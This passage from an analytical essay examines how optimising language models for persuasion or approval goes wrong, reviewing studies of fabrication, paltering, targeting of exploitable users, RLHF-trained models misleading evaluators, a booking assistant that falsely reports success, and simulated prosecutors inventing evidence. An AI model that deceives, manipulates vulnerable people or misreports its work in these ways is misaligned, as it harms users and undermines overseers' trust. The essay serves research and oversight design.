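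These figures imply that the conversations in which the model complied raised belief by roughly 7.8 points. Of the 7.4 points lost overall, about four would come from less persuasive arguments and about three from the model's failure to comply. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to non-compliance, which seems to understate the effect of the weaker arguments. But the model may have complied more often when a theory had some true evidence behind it. If so, the 64 percent figure is too favourable to truthful arguments for conspiracy theories in general.

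Arguing against the theories did not become detectably less persuasive. The drop from 12.9 points to 11.0 could easily be due to chance, although a small loss is still possible. The researchers didn't preregister the third experiment separately and describe its results as exploratory.

The difference in topics could explain why this result seems to conflict with the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which telling a model to fabricate didn't make it more persuasive. A model can usually find true facts for either side of a political issue, so false ones add little, but it has much less true evidence to draw on for the claim that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour.

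The fourth experiment compared four newer models, again with permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Belief after arguing for | Belief after arguing against | False claims, for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

The model with the fewest false claims raised belief the most. This suggests that the share of false claims is a poor guide to persuasion, although a comparison of three models that differ in many ways can't show that false claims don't help. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of the conversations in which it was supposed to argue for it. Belief among participants assigned to the "for" condition fell by 14.0 points on average.

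### Misleading people with true facts

Under the truth constraint, the model still raised belief in theories that were mostly false. Costello and colleagues describe this as paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. The model could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context, or place true claims side by side so that they implied something false. For example, it could say that governments have seeded clouds and kept some weather research secret, and leave the participant to conclude that ordinary aircraft trails are part of a secret programme.

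Paltering also occurred without the constraint. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for the theory still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. An accuracy floor like the one proposed for strong selection would not exclude these conversations.

Whether paltering exploits a bias depends on what the participant could have noticed. Cloud seeding would exist whether or not the conspiracy theory were true, so it is weak evidence for the theory, and someone who treats it as strong evidence has weighed it wrongly. If the model instead left out facts on the other side, the participant may have weighed everything she saw correctly. Costello and colleagues' experiments don't separate these cases. Raters could separate them by estimating how much attitude change the claims warrant as presented, and then how much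 they warrant with the missing context.

### Confident persuaders in a paid quiz

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested truthful and deceptive persuasion on questions with verifiable answers. In their main experiment, 888 people answered ten two-option questions covering trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. They rewarded quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for successful persuasion.

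When the persuader argued for the right answer, quiz takers chose it 88.6 percent of the time with Claude and 85.1 percent with a human. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, they chose it 45.7 percent of the time with Claude and 35.4 percent with a human. Each question had only two options, so everyone who didn't follow a deceptive persuader was correct. Switching Claude from truthful to deceptive therefore reduced correct answers from 88.6 to 54.3 percent, a drop of 34 points, compared with 20 points for human persuaders.

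Claude's advantage over humans was larger for deception (10.3 points) than for truthful persuasion (3.5 points), although truthful persuaders had less room to do better. Both Claude and humans were still much more persuasive when they argued for the truth, whereas truthful and deceptive persuasion were almost equally effective in Costello and colleagues' first two experiments. The results probably differed because quiz takers already knew some of the answers, while Costello and colleagues recruited only people who were unsure.

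Liu and colleagues' analysis of the conversations suggests that Claude may have been more persuasive because it expressed more conviction. If it sounded equally sure when arguing for the wrong answer, its confidence was a cue without the knowledge that normally comes with it. The researchers didn't vary confidence separately, so this explanation is plausible but hasn't been demonstrated.

Claude's influence also declined over the ten questions, while the human persuaders' influence did not. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to people finding out that the AI was unreliable. We would expect this from the argument about proxies if the rule is learned, but the quiz takers may have been learning to distrust this particular partner rather than confidence in general.

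### Counting cues doesn't show whether they worked

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both how often a model used manipulative cues and whether people changed their minds. Its nine studies covered public policy, finance and health, and had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and had it discuss one of these topics with participants. In one condition, they told the model to use specific manipulative cues. In another, they told it not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. A control group instead read information cards that also favoured one side.

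The model used manipulative cues in 30.3 percent of its responses when the researchers asked it to and in 8.8 percent when they did not. But how often it used them didn't consistently predict how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed, so the frequency of cues may be a poor measure of how persuasive a model is.

The evidence about individual cues is correlational. The model may have used particular cues more with participants who resisted, which would make effective cues look useless. Akbulut and colleagues also define manipulation to include misrepresenting information as well as exploiting biases. Their results give good reason to measure cues and their effects separately, but don't show how much of the persuasion came from biases.

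### When answers move but attitudes don't

The last link in the chain can fail even if the message has no effect on what people believe. Residents who read a council message in favour of the speed limit can guess what the council hopes to hear, and some may answer accordingly. Psychologists call this a demand effect. The control group read about library opening hours and got no such hint, so subtracting its average doesn't remove this effect.

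Concern about demand effects is easy to exaggerate. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that these effects are not a meaningful problem in online experiments. They also draw on their fourth experiment, in which participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the AI argued for the theory, the proportion did not change significantly with Claude (up 8.8 points), Grok (up 8.5) or Gemini. Costello and colleagues reason that if participants had simply been trying to please the researchers, their sharing intentions would have moved along with their beliefs.

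This argument rests on the assumption that the pressure to please was equal for both questions. Moving a slider to rate belief is easy, but people may hesitate to say they would post a conspiracy theory under their own name. A demand effect could therefore have raised the belief ratings more than the sharing ratings. The simpler explanation is still that people believed the theories more but were cautious about sharing them.

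The demand problem is more serious for the correction at the end of these experiments. Participants who had heard the case for a theory then read that the AI might have used false information, confirmed that they understood this, and had a second conversation that rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The rebuttals may well have worked, but few participants could have missed what the researchers now wanted them to think.

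To estimate how much residents' guesses about its hopes affect their answers, the council can tell some readers of message 37 before the survey that it expects the message to increase support, and tell others that it expects the message to reduce support. If the two groups' answers differ by 1 point, these guesses are unlikely to explain much of a 7-point score. If the answers differ by 8 points, most of the score could come from residents being polite.

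It is better to make inaccurate answers cost money. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, participants lost money if they agreed with a wrong answer to be polite, and Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to make a financial commitment based on their final view. The council can't pay residents for correct opinions, but it could pay them for accurate forecasts, such as the number of injuries this year on roads that adopt the limit.

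### Testing a cue and correcting the failure

To find out whether a cue raises the score, the team has to vary the cue while keeping the reasons fixed, then vary the reasons while keeping the cue fixed. Comparing existing long and short messages isn't enough, because the long ones may also have better reasons.

The team could write four versions of message 12 and assign them to residents at random. Here are some illustrative scores:

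| | 80 words | 300 words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reasons | 2 | 5 |
| Strong reasons | 4 | 7 |

Padding a message raises its score by 3 points, while replacing weak reasons with strong ones raises it by 2, so a team that revised messages to raise their scores would learn to pad them. If raters who haven't seen the scores estimate that the strong reasons warrant at least 4 points more than the weak ones, residents are also giving the reasons too little weight.

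If answers vary by 25 points, a study needs about 4,900 residents across the four versions to detect a 2-point effect of length 80 percent of the time. It needs about four times as many to detect a 2-point difference between the effects of length on strong and weak messages. This helps explain why Wood and colleagues, with 120 students, could not settle how the effect of length depends on knowledge.

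Keeping the reasons fixed is difficult because extra detail can be evidence, and a change of tone can imply that the writer has better data. Raters should confirm that the two versions give the same reasons. The team can also add the cue to a message that argues against the speed limit. If a confident tone adds 3 points whichever side the message takes, and the team can add it at will, the tone gives residents no information about the limit.

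The simplest correction is to standardise the cues. If every message has 150 words and a neutral tone, writers can't gain by changing the length or tone. The team must also send the messages in that form, since restoring the confident tone afterwards would undo the correction. The team can instead accept a revision only if raters agree that it adds a reason, corrects an error or makes an existing reason clearer. This still lets writers improve their messages, but it takes more of the raters' time.

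Statistical adjustment is less reliable. If a team training a reward model subtracts the estimated effect of length from its predictions, a writer or model may switch to another cue that the team hasn't measured. Subtracting too much would also penalise messages that are long because they contain more reasons.

To detect paltering, raters need to judge the whole case and not only each claim. They could ask what a well-informed opponent would add, and whether the conclusion would still follow. A writer who has to include that context can't mislead with true facts alone.

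The team could also ask residents to judge each argument before they say how far they agree with the limit. The least knowledgeable students in Wood and colleagues' study recognised weak arguments when asked, but they were asked only after they had given their opinions. Asking first might lead people to use what they notice, and the council could test this by randomising the order of the questions.

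## Adversarial failure when the persuader has other aims

A writer who pads a message by mistake will probably stop once the council explains the problem, but a consultancy that earns more when its messages score well has a reason to look for another cue.

### Campbell's law and the cobra effects

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial failures by where the agent's aims come from. In adversarial misalignment, the agent already has aims of its own, while in a cobra effect, the evaluator creates the problem by offering a reward.

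Campbell's law concerns aims the agent already had. The American social psychologist Donald Campbell observed that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the processes they use it to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant model this with a goal and a metric for each party:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A × X

The evaluator has a goal, G_R, and a metric, M_R. The agent has its own goal, G_A, and its own metric, M_A. X is anything that raises M_R without serving G_R. The agent chooses M_A after seeing M_R, and filters the candidates before the evaluator does.

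Suppose the consultancy also sells speed cameras. G_A is 1 for a message that promotes cameras and −1 for one that doesn't, and X is the effect of a message's cues, either 2 points or −2. The consultancy submits only messages for which G_A × X is positive, so its camera messages all have strong cues and its other messages all have weak ones. The submissions look balanced because half of them promote cameras, but the council will almost always pick one from that half. Without the council's selection, the filter would be useless to the consultancy, because a high M_A doesn't make it more likely that a message promotes cameras, provided the cue effects average zero.

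Cobra effects take their name from a story, possibly untrue, about colonial India. British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect it, and there were more cobras at the end than at the beginning. In symbols, the reward adds the evaluator's metric to the agent's original goal:

new G_A = old G_A + M_R

In a normal cobra effect, the agent changes a cause of the metric that the evaluator overlooked or that had never varied before. For example, if all the council's earlier messages were plain text, the consultancy could add a frightening photograph. This is a causal failure in which the agent, rather than the evaluator, makes the change.

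In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects among options. For each of the ten messages it submits, the consultancy might write 100 drafts, test them on its own panel and submit the best one. The message the council picks is then roughly the best of 1,000, though the council knows of only ten. Selection this strong can cause extremal failure, and the council can't detect it from its own records. An auditor should therefore ask suppliers how many drafts they tested.

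### Clients, authors and models

The agent could be a client who wants people convinced and doesn't care how, such as a campaign group that submits messages to the council. Paying for points didn't create this aim, so the council can't remove it by paying differently. It is easier to deal with an author who would happily give good reasons but needs the work and knows how the council chooses messages. A flat fee would remove much of that author's incentive to chase points.

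A language model trained on the metric is harder to classify, because it may have no aims besides those it acquired in training. Experiments on such models can still show what kind of behaviour the metric rewards.

### Learning which users to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on approval, which is closely related to attitude change. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the simulated users gave the chatbot's replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the researchers trained it towards replies that got a thumbs up and away from those that got a thumbs down.

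The conversations covered emotional support, booking travel, advice about risky choices, and politics. When every simulated user gave exploitable feedback, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For example, the booking assistant used a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the assistant learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

In the emotional support conversations, the researchers then made only some of the users exploitable. These users approved when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2 percent of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. It also learned to do this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

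A metric that averages attitude change across users can reward a persuader for manipulating only the exploitable ones. Suppose a manipulative reply raises an exploitable user's score by 50 points and lowers anyone else's by 5. If 2 percent of users are exploitable, sending the reply to everyone lowers the average by 3.9 points, but sending it only to them raises the average by 1 point. An auditor who sees only the average can't distinguish this from a good reply that moved everyone by 1 point. If the auditor also reads 50 random conversations, there is a 36 percent chance that none of them involves an exploitable user. Reading about 150 lowers that chance to 5 percent.

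Standard tests for flattery and toxicity did no better, since the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original model when 2 percent of users were exploitable. Williams and colleagues found that adding safety data to the training helped little, even when it made up 75 percent of the total. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking at all.

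All the users were simulated, and the researchers deliberately included exploitable ones. The experiment is therefore evidence that training can find such users if they exist, but it doesn't measure how many there are.

### Convincing people of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training a model affects real people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that a reward model predicts people will approve. The researchers applied it to two models with 7 billion parameters, one answering questions about long stories and the other writing programs. Instead of using a reward model for the programs, they gave an automatic reward when a program passed two simple tests of the kind people tend to write.

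They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the outputs. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students ten minutes per program, and both earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how much approval rose, in percentage points, and how often people approved wrong outputs, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

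| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model for general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The story model invented evidence before and after training, but people found the later inventions more convincing. It also selected passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and argued for it more consistently.

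The main dispute is about how realistic the training was. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the stories short. In about 86 to 88 percent of examples, the model couldn't have worked out the right answer from the text it received. The reward models received none of the story, so they could reward an answer only for sounding right.

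Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, but in the original experiment it had stayed around 50 percent. They didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues told them that the missing stories were part of the design, because human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the stories either.

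The critique makes Wen and colleagues' experiment poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which developers would normally give the model enough information to be right. The experiment is more relevant to the council, because residents who score a message usually haven't seen the evidence behind it, and a consultancy with little evidence can only try to sound right. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for user feedback has misled people in real products. One of them, Micah Carroll, co-led the experiments on simulated users.

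### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for approval as sellers, election candidates and social media users. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different biographies chose between them. The researchers trained the model on the winning message, and in one version also on what the simulated people thought of both messages. They told the models to be truthful throughout.

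The trained models won somewhat more often against their untrained versions. The largest gain was Qwen's on social media, where it won 57.5 percent of comparisons. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent.

El and Zou report that disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6 percent, but few of its posts contained any to begin with. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training with the audience's thoughts.

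| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist language in elections | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

On 1,024 test cases, the number of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49, while the number of its pitches misrepresenting the product rose only from about 9 to 13. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, election disinformation didn't change on average, but populist language and product misrepresentation still increased.

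Competition for approval can therefore make messages less accurate, but it doesn't always, and the effect depends on the audience. The experiment also can't show that the false claims won the extra approval. Qwen misrepresented products more often, though its win rate barely rose.

### Whether a trained model has other aims

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes incentive from intent. A model has an incentive to manipulate if doing so increases its reward in training. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. A model can have the incentive without acting on it, and can manipulate someone by chance, without intent.

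All three experiments created an incentive, but it is much less clear that any created intent. Carroll and colleagues discuss testing whether an agent adapts, meaning that it would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. The test has to apply to the finished model. If residents stop trusting long messages and the team retrains its model on new scores, the model will write shorter ones, but this shows only that the training process adapts. The evidence of an aim would be stronger if the finished model, without further training or instructions to persuade, switched to another cue in response to residents' distrust of long messages.

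The chatbot that singled out exploitable users passes part of this test, since the same trained model treated different users differently. But it may only have learned which user descriptions went with which rewards. Researchers could describe how a type of user absent from training responds, and see whether the chatbot finds a suitable approach.

A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence. Williams and colleagues let their chatbot write private reasoning before it replied, and found that it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while planning to deceive them. They warn that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its reply.

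Looking inside the model hasn't settled the question either. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had been nearly perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but on their own model it did little better than guessing. Either the model had no hidden intention, or the detector couldn't find one that had arisen in a different way.

A model with a known hidden aim helps to calibrate such methods. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) provides one for this purpose. The model exploits the biases of reward models and conceals that it does so. Because its developers trained it to behave this way, researchers can use it to test whether an auditor would notice such an aim, but not whether ordinary training produces one.

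On this evidence, it is safer to describe the models in these experiments as strong optimisers. If a developer trains such a model on the developer's own metric, the failure is causal or extremal for the developer. If a campaign group uses the model to write messages for the council, the failure is adversarial for the council even if the model has no aims. The distinction between an optimiser and a model with a hidden aim matters most when testing a correction. An optimiser that does well on a better metric will probably do equally well in similar cases later, but a model with a hidden aim might behave well only while it expects someone to check.

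### The cheapest route to a higher score

An agent that cares only about the score should use whatever raises it most cheaply. As an illustration, suppose the consultancy can gain 2 points in several ways, including inventing a figure. If the council's checkers catch one invented figure in five and fine the consultancy £5,000 each time, the fines add an average of £1,000 to the cost of inventing one.

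| Way of gaining 2 points | Cost without checks | Average cost with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Research another good reason | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Add a vivid story and a confident tone | £200 | £200 |
| Invent a figure | £50 | £1,050 |

The consultancy invents a figure when there are no checks. Checks lead it to add the story and the tone instead, which contain nothing false. If the council also standardises tone and bans stories, inventing a figure is again cheaper than doing the research unless the fine exceeds £9,750.

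Adversarial failure therefore leads to bias exploitation only under some conditions. Senders are likely to fabricate claims when receivers can't check them and nobody else does. They are likely to use pressure when they already have power over the receivers, as a landlord has over tenants. They are likely to exploit biases when someone checks the facts but not the cues, and when receivers share an error that senders can trigger at will. An accuracy check on its own may thus lead senders to replace false claims with misleading true ones, much as the booking assistant did when the filter removed its lies.

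We should also expect the agent to concentrate on the receivers who are easiest to influence, if it can identify them. Whether this counts as bias exploitation depends on why they are easy to influence. Being unable to check a figure, or depending on the sender, is not an error in weighing evidence. The booking assistant's lies would have worked on anyone, because no user could see the error. The exploitable users in the emotional support conversations did have a weakness of their own, but it was closer to a wish for approval than to an error in weighing evidence.

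To check whether a message's effect is concentrated in a few residents, the council's team can measure how far each type of resident moved, as well as the average. If most of message 37's 7-point effect came from a small group, the team should find out what its members have in common. A large effect on people who know little about road safety is suspicious only if it goes well beyond the change warranted for them.

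### Hiding or rotating the metric

In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of Campbell's law, the agent must see the evaluator's metric before choosing its own. The council could therefore keep its scoring secret. Hiding who does the scoring also helps. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who rate it, so it can't target their individual weaknesses as it can with users. It can still exploit weaknesses that most annotators share.

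Keeping a metric secret protects it less if it resembles one the agent has already been optimized for. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators wrote their own tests for each program, and the model had never seen these tests in training. Incorrect programs from the trained model could still pass all of the evaluator's tests. In one example, such a program passed 26.8 percent of the benchmark's full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3 percent but usually failed the evaluator's first test. The training reward had also consisted of simple tests, and people tend to write similar ones.

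A consultancy can also work out the council's metric by seeing which of its own messages reach the shortlist. The council could tell suppliers less about the results, but honest writers would then find it harder to learn what a good message looks like. It is better to publish the goal and the criteria for what counts as a good reason, and to hide only which messages the team will check closely.

Rotation means changing the metric from round to round. The council might collect all the messages and then choose at random between attitude change, the accuracy of residents' forecasts and raters' scores for the reasons given. If a cue adds 3 points to attitude change and nothing to the other two, its average benefit falls to 1 point, though it may still be worth adding if it takes little effort. Rotation achieves nothing if the metrics share an error, as three differently worded surveys of agreement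 would.

### An opponent who can answer

The council could instead let someone with the opposite aim reply to each message. Both sides can use a confident tone, so its effect should roughly cancel out, but the side that is right should find good reasons more easily.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this works. Judges answered questions about science fiction stories that they couldn't read. In a debate, two language models that had read the story argued for different answers over three rounds. In the comparison condition, one model, acting as a lone adviser, argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. The researchers limited each format to 900 words in total, so neither had an advantage in length. The table gives the percentage of questions that judges answered correctly.

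| Judge | No help | Lone adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Language models | 48 | 54 | 76 |

The researchers then made the debaters and advisers more persuasive, mainly by best-of-*n* sampling, with another language model scoring the candidates. Judges became less accurate as lone advisers became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. The result also held for judges whose preferences had played no part in the selection, but all the judges in this comparison were language models. The human judges saw only highly optimised debaters.

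The design depended on a tool that marked whether each quotation came from the story. Khan and colleagues note that without it, a debater could invent another version of the plot and the judge could not tell. The models, including GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, are now old, and their developers had trained them to be fairly honest. The researchers say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

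Later results are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before a debate to 57.6 percent after it. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent in one setting. With Claude Sonnet 4, it fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although that drop could be due to chance (p = .068).

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate gives a weaker judge better labels for training a stronger model, and its title indicates that it does. It also cites research from 2025 that compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but all four methods did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

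*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that, on questions without a known right answer, models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. This is encouraging only insofar as those positions are right. When models could choose a side, they tended to choose one that suited the judge's described character rather than the one they had previously favoured. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had an advantage.

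The council could pay someone to answer each shortlisted message and show residents both texts in random order. It should also check the facts in both, as the quotation tool did for the debates. The opponent also has other aims and may exploit a different bias, so the two sides' cues won't always cancel out. For example, supporters of the speed limit can tell a vivid story about an injured child, while opponents may have nothing as vivid to say about longer journeys.

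## Telling the four failures apart in one training run

When a message or a trained model scores well without giving good reasons, an auditor can narrow down the cause by asking five questions. The table gives the answers to expect for each failure.

| Question | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the effect shrink with fresh receivers of the same kind? | Yes, toward the average | No | No | No |
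| Do the reasons get worse only past some selection strength? | No, they usually keep improving | Yes | No, one revision can be enough | Not necessarily |
| Does a cue raise the score when the reasons stay the same? | Possibly | Possibly | Yes, if the sender added a cue | Yes, if a cue is the cheapest route |
| Is the effect concentrated on susceptible receivers? | No | Not necessarily | Only if the cue works mainly on them | Yes, if the agent can identify them |
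| Does the sender know that its claims are false? | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Often |

One case can fit several columns. None of the answers establishes bias exploitation, which also requires evidence that receivers changed their attitudes more than the claims would justify if true.

### Training prosecutors on a juror's belief

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors and rewarded them for moving a simulated juror towards conviction. They used a dataset of trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) built this dataset from the trials. Each of the 1,221 cases has a fixed list of evidence,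 which makes invented claims easier to identify. Wei, Desai and colleagues trained the prosecutor models on 1,121 cases and tested them on the other 100.

The senders were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have about 4 and 8 billion parameters. In each game, a sender argued its side in three rounds of about 500 words each. The receiver, a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, read the sender's arguments and a description of the case, but not the list of evidence. After each round, it gave a probability that the defendant was guilty. A neutral receiver started at 0.5, while a stubborn one started at 0.1 and had instructions to discount weak or rhetorical arguments.

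The reward was the receiver's final belief minus its starting belief, plus a small bonus for using the right format. The sender's prompt included an instruction to be honest, but honesty didn't affect the reward. Each of the 100 training steps compared several attempts at the same case and made those with higher rewards more likely. The table shows the results on the test cases with the stubborn receiver.

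| | Before training | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift, Qwen3-4B | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Belief shift, Qwen3-8B | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Fabricated claims per game | about 1 | more than 6 |

Since this receiver starts at 0.1, no sender can shift it by more than 0.9.

Another copy of the receiver's model checked the arguments for 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which Wei and colleagues label misaligned. Those 11 include false information, misrepresentation of real evidence, and what they call belief coercion. In belief coercion, the sender dictates the conclusion, for example by announcing that the probability of guilt is now over 90 percent. The checking model counted a claim as fabricated only if the sender asserted a specific new fact, such as a named witness or a dated document.

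After training, the number of different misaligned strategies per game was more than 25 percent higher, and the number of fabrications had more than quadrupled. Each strategy counts once no matter how often the sender uses it, so an auditor who tracked only the kinds of misconduct would have missed most of the change.

### Luck, selection strength and missing evidence

The test cases played no part in training, so luck can't explain these results. The senders also fabricated more in two settings they had never trained in, one where a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house and one where a nutritionist advises a patient. Qwen3-8B's fabrications there more than doubled after training.

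Extremal failure is harder to rule out. Wei and colleagues report that fabrications increased throughout training, so there is no obvious early stage when stronger selection was harmless. But they counted fabrications and did not score the overall quality of the reasons, which might have improved at first and then worsened.

In one of their examples, the trained Qwen3-4B also resembles the council's writer who had run out of reliable facts. George Ackerman and David Gutteridge were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first round, the juror put the probability of guilt at 45 percent. The model wrote in its reasoning that it lacked direct proof of the theft. It then told the juror about a confession in Gutteridge's handwriting and a surveillance video from a public house, with times given to the minute. Neither was in the evidence, and public houses had no video cameras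 before 1913.

The sender had run out of strong evidence, but it still had real, weaker evidence it hadn't used, such as testimony that Gutteridge had been sober and Ackerman drunk. To find out whether this is typical, researchers could compare how often the senders fabricate in strong and weak cases. This would take little extra work, because Cheng and colleagues have already had a language model rate how strongly each item of evidence supports guilt. If the fabrications are mostly in weak cases, part of the failure is extremal.

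### Which strategies went with larger shifts

To see which strategies the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 conversations with the stubborn receiver. The senders argued the 100 test cases under an ordinary prompt, a prompt that described all 42 strategies, or a prompt that allowed only one. For each strategy, they calculated the correlation between its use and the receiver's final belief, after subtracting average differences between cases and between combinations of prompt and sender.

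Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest positive correlations and increased most in training. But logical appeal and anchoring, which the researchers label as aligned, also had positive correlations. The reward did not favour misconduct in particular, because a sound inference and an invented confession scored the same if they moved the juror equally far.

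These correlations don't show that the strategies caused the shifts. The sender sees the juror's belief after each round, so that belief can affect which strategy the sender uses next. In a forgery case, the juror was already at 92 percent when Qwen3-8B announced that the probability of guilt was "98% or higher." The announcement counts as belief coercion in a game with a high final belief, although most of the shift came before it. A sender might also resort to pressure when a juror won't move, which would make pressure look less effective than it is.

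A better test could use the same conversations to compare the average belief under each single-strategy prompt. The total of 8,800 conversations is what two models would produce by arguing 100 cases once under each of 44 prompts, 42 of which each allow only one strategy. If they were produced that way, every strategy faces the same cases, so the comparison would be close to an experiment. It would still be imperfect, because a sender told to use only one strategy may not follow that instruction.

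Researchers would have to edit the arguments to test a cue while holding the reasons fixed. They could take one argument and end it with "the probability of guilt is now 90 percent", with the same sentence but a figure of 60 percent, or with no figure. If the juror's answer followed the figure, the juror would be making the same kind of error as the resident whose estimate moves toward a raffle number.

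Cheng and colleagues similarly varied the order of the evidence, showing language models the same items with the most incriminating either first or last. A receiver that weighs evidence correctly should reach the same final belief in both cases. They found that the models' beliefs depended partly on the order. So a sender may be able to gain something by changing only the order, though probably less than by inventing a confession.

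### More fabrication against a harder juror

Williams and colleagues' chatbot singled out gullible users, but Wei and colleagues found more fabrication against the juror that was harder to persuade. Senders fabricated in nearly all games after training against the stubborn juror, compared with 73 percent after training against the neutral one.

The reason may be that the stubborn juror's instructions tell it to require "compelling, specific, and well-supported proof" and to let circumstantial points barely change its mind. A sender with only circumstantial evidence can't meet this demand without inventing something specific. Scepticism about rhetoric made fabrication more attractive to the sender, much as the council's restrictions on tone and stories did for the consultancy.

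The comparison doesn't rule out targeting, because each sender trained against only one type of juror and had no reason to distinguish between types. A better test would train one sender against a mixture of jurors and describe each juror to it beforehand. If the sender used fabrications only on jurors who never questioned them, the failure would look more adversarial.

### What the senders knew about their fabrications

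Wei and colleagues also tested whether the senders could recognise claims they had invented. The researchers call it deception when a sender knows that a claim is unsupported and presents it anyway, and hallucination when the sender takes the claim to be part of the evidence.

They collected fabricated claims from each model at the start of training, after 50 steps and after 100 steps. They then asked each version of the model whether the claims were true. In the direct version, the model received the case, the evidence and the claim. In the in-role version, it received the conversation up to the point where the claim appeared, and was told that the judge had interrupted with a question it must answer truthfully.

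One claim came from the 1804 trial of Francis Smith for murdering Thomas Millwood after weeks of rumours about a ghost in Hammersmith. A sender had stated that nobody reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing, and the researchers asked whether this was accurate.

The results support a mixture of the two explanations. Each version of the model recognised fabrications from late in training more easily than early ones, so the senders' fabrications had become more blatant. But on a fixed set of claims, later versions of the model accepted more of them as true. All versions made more mistakes in role than when asked directly.

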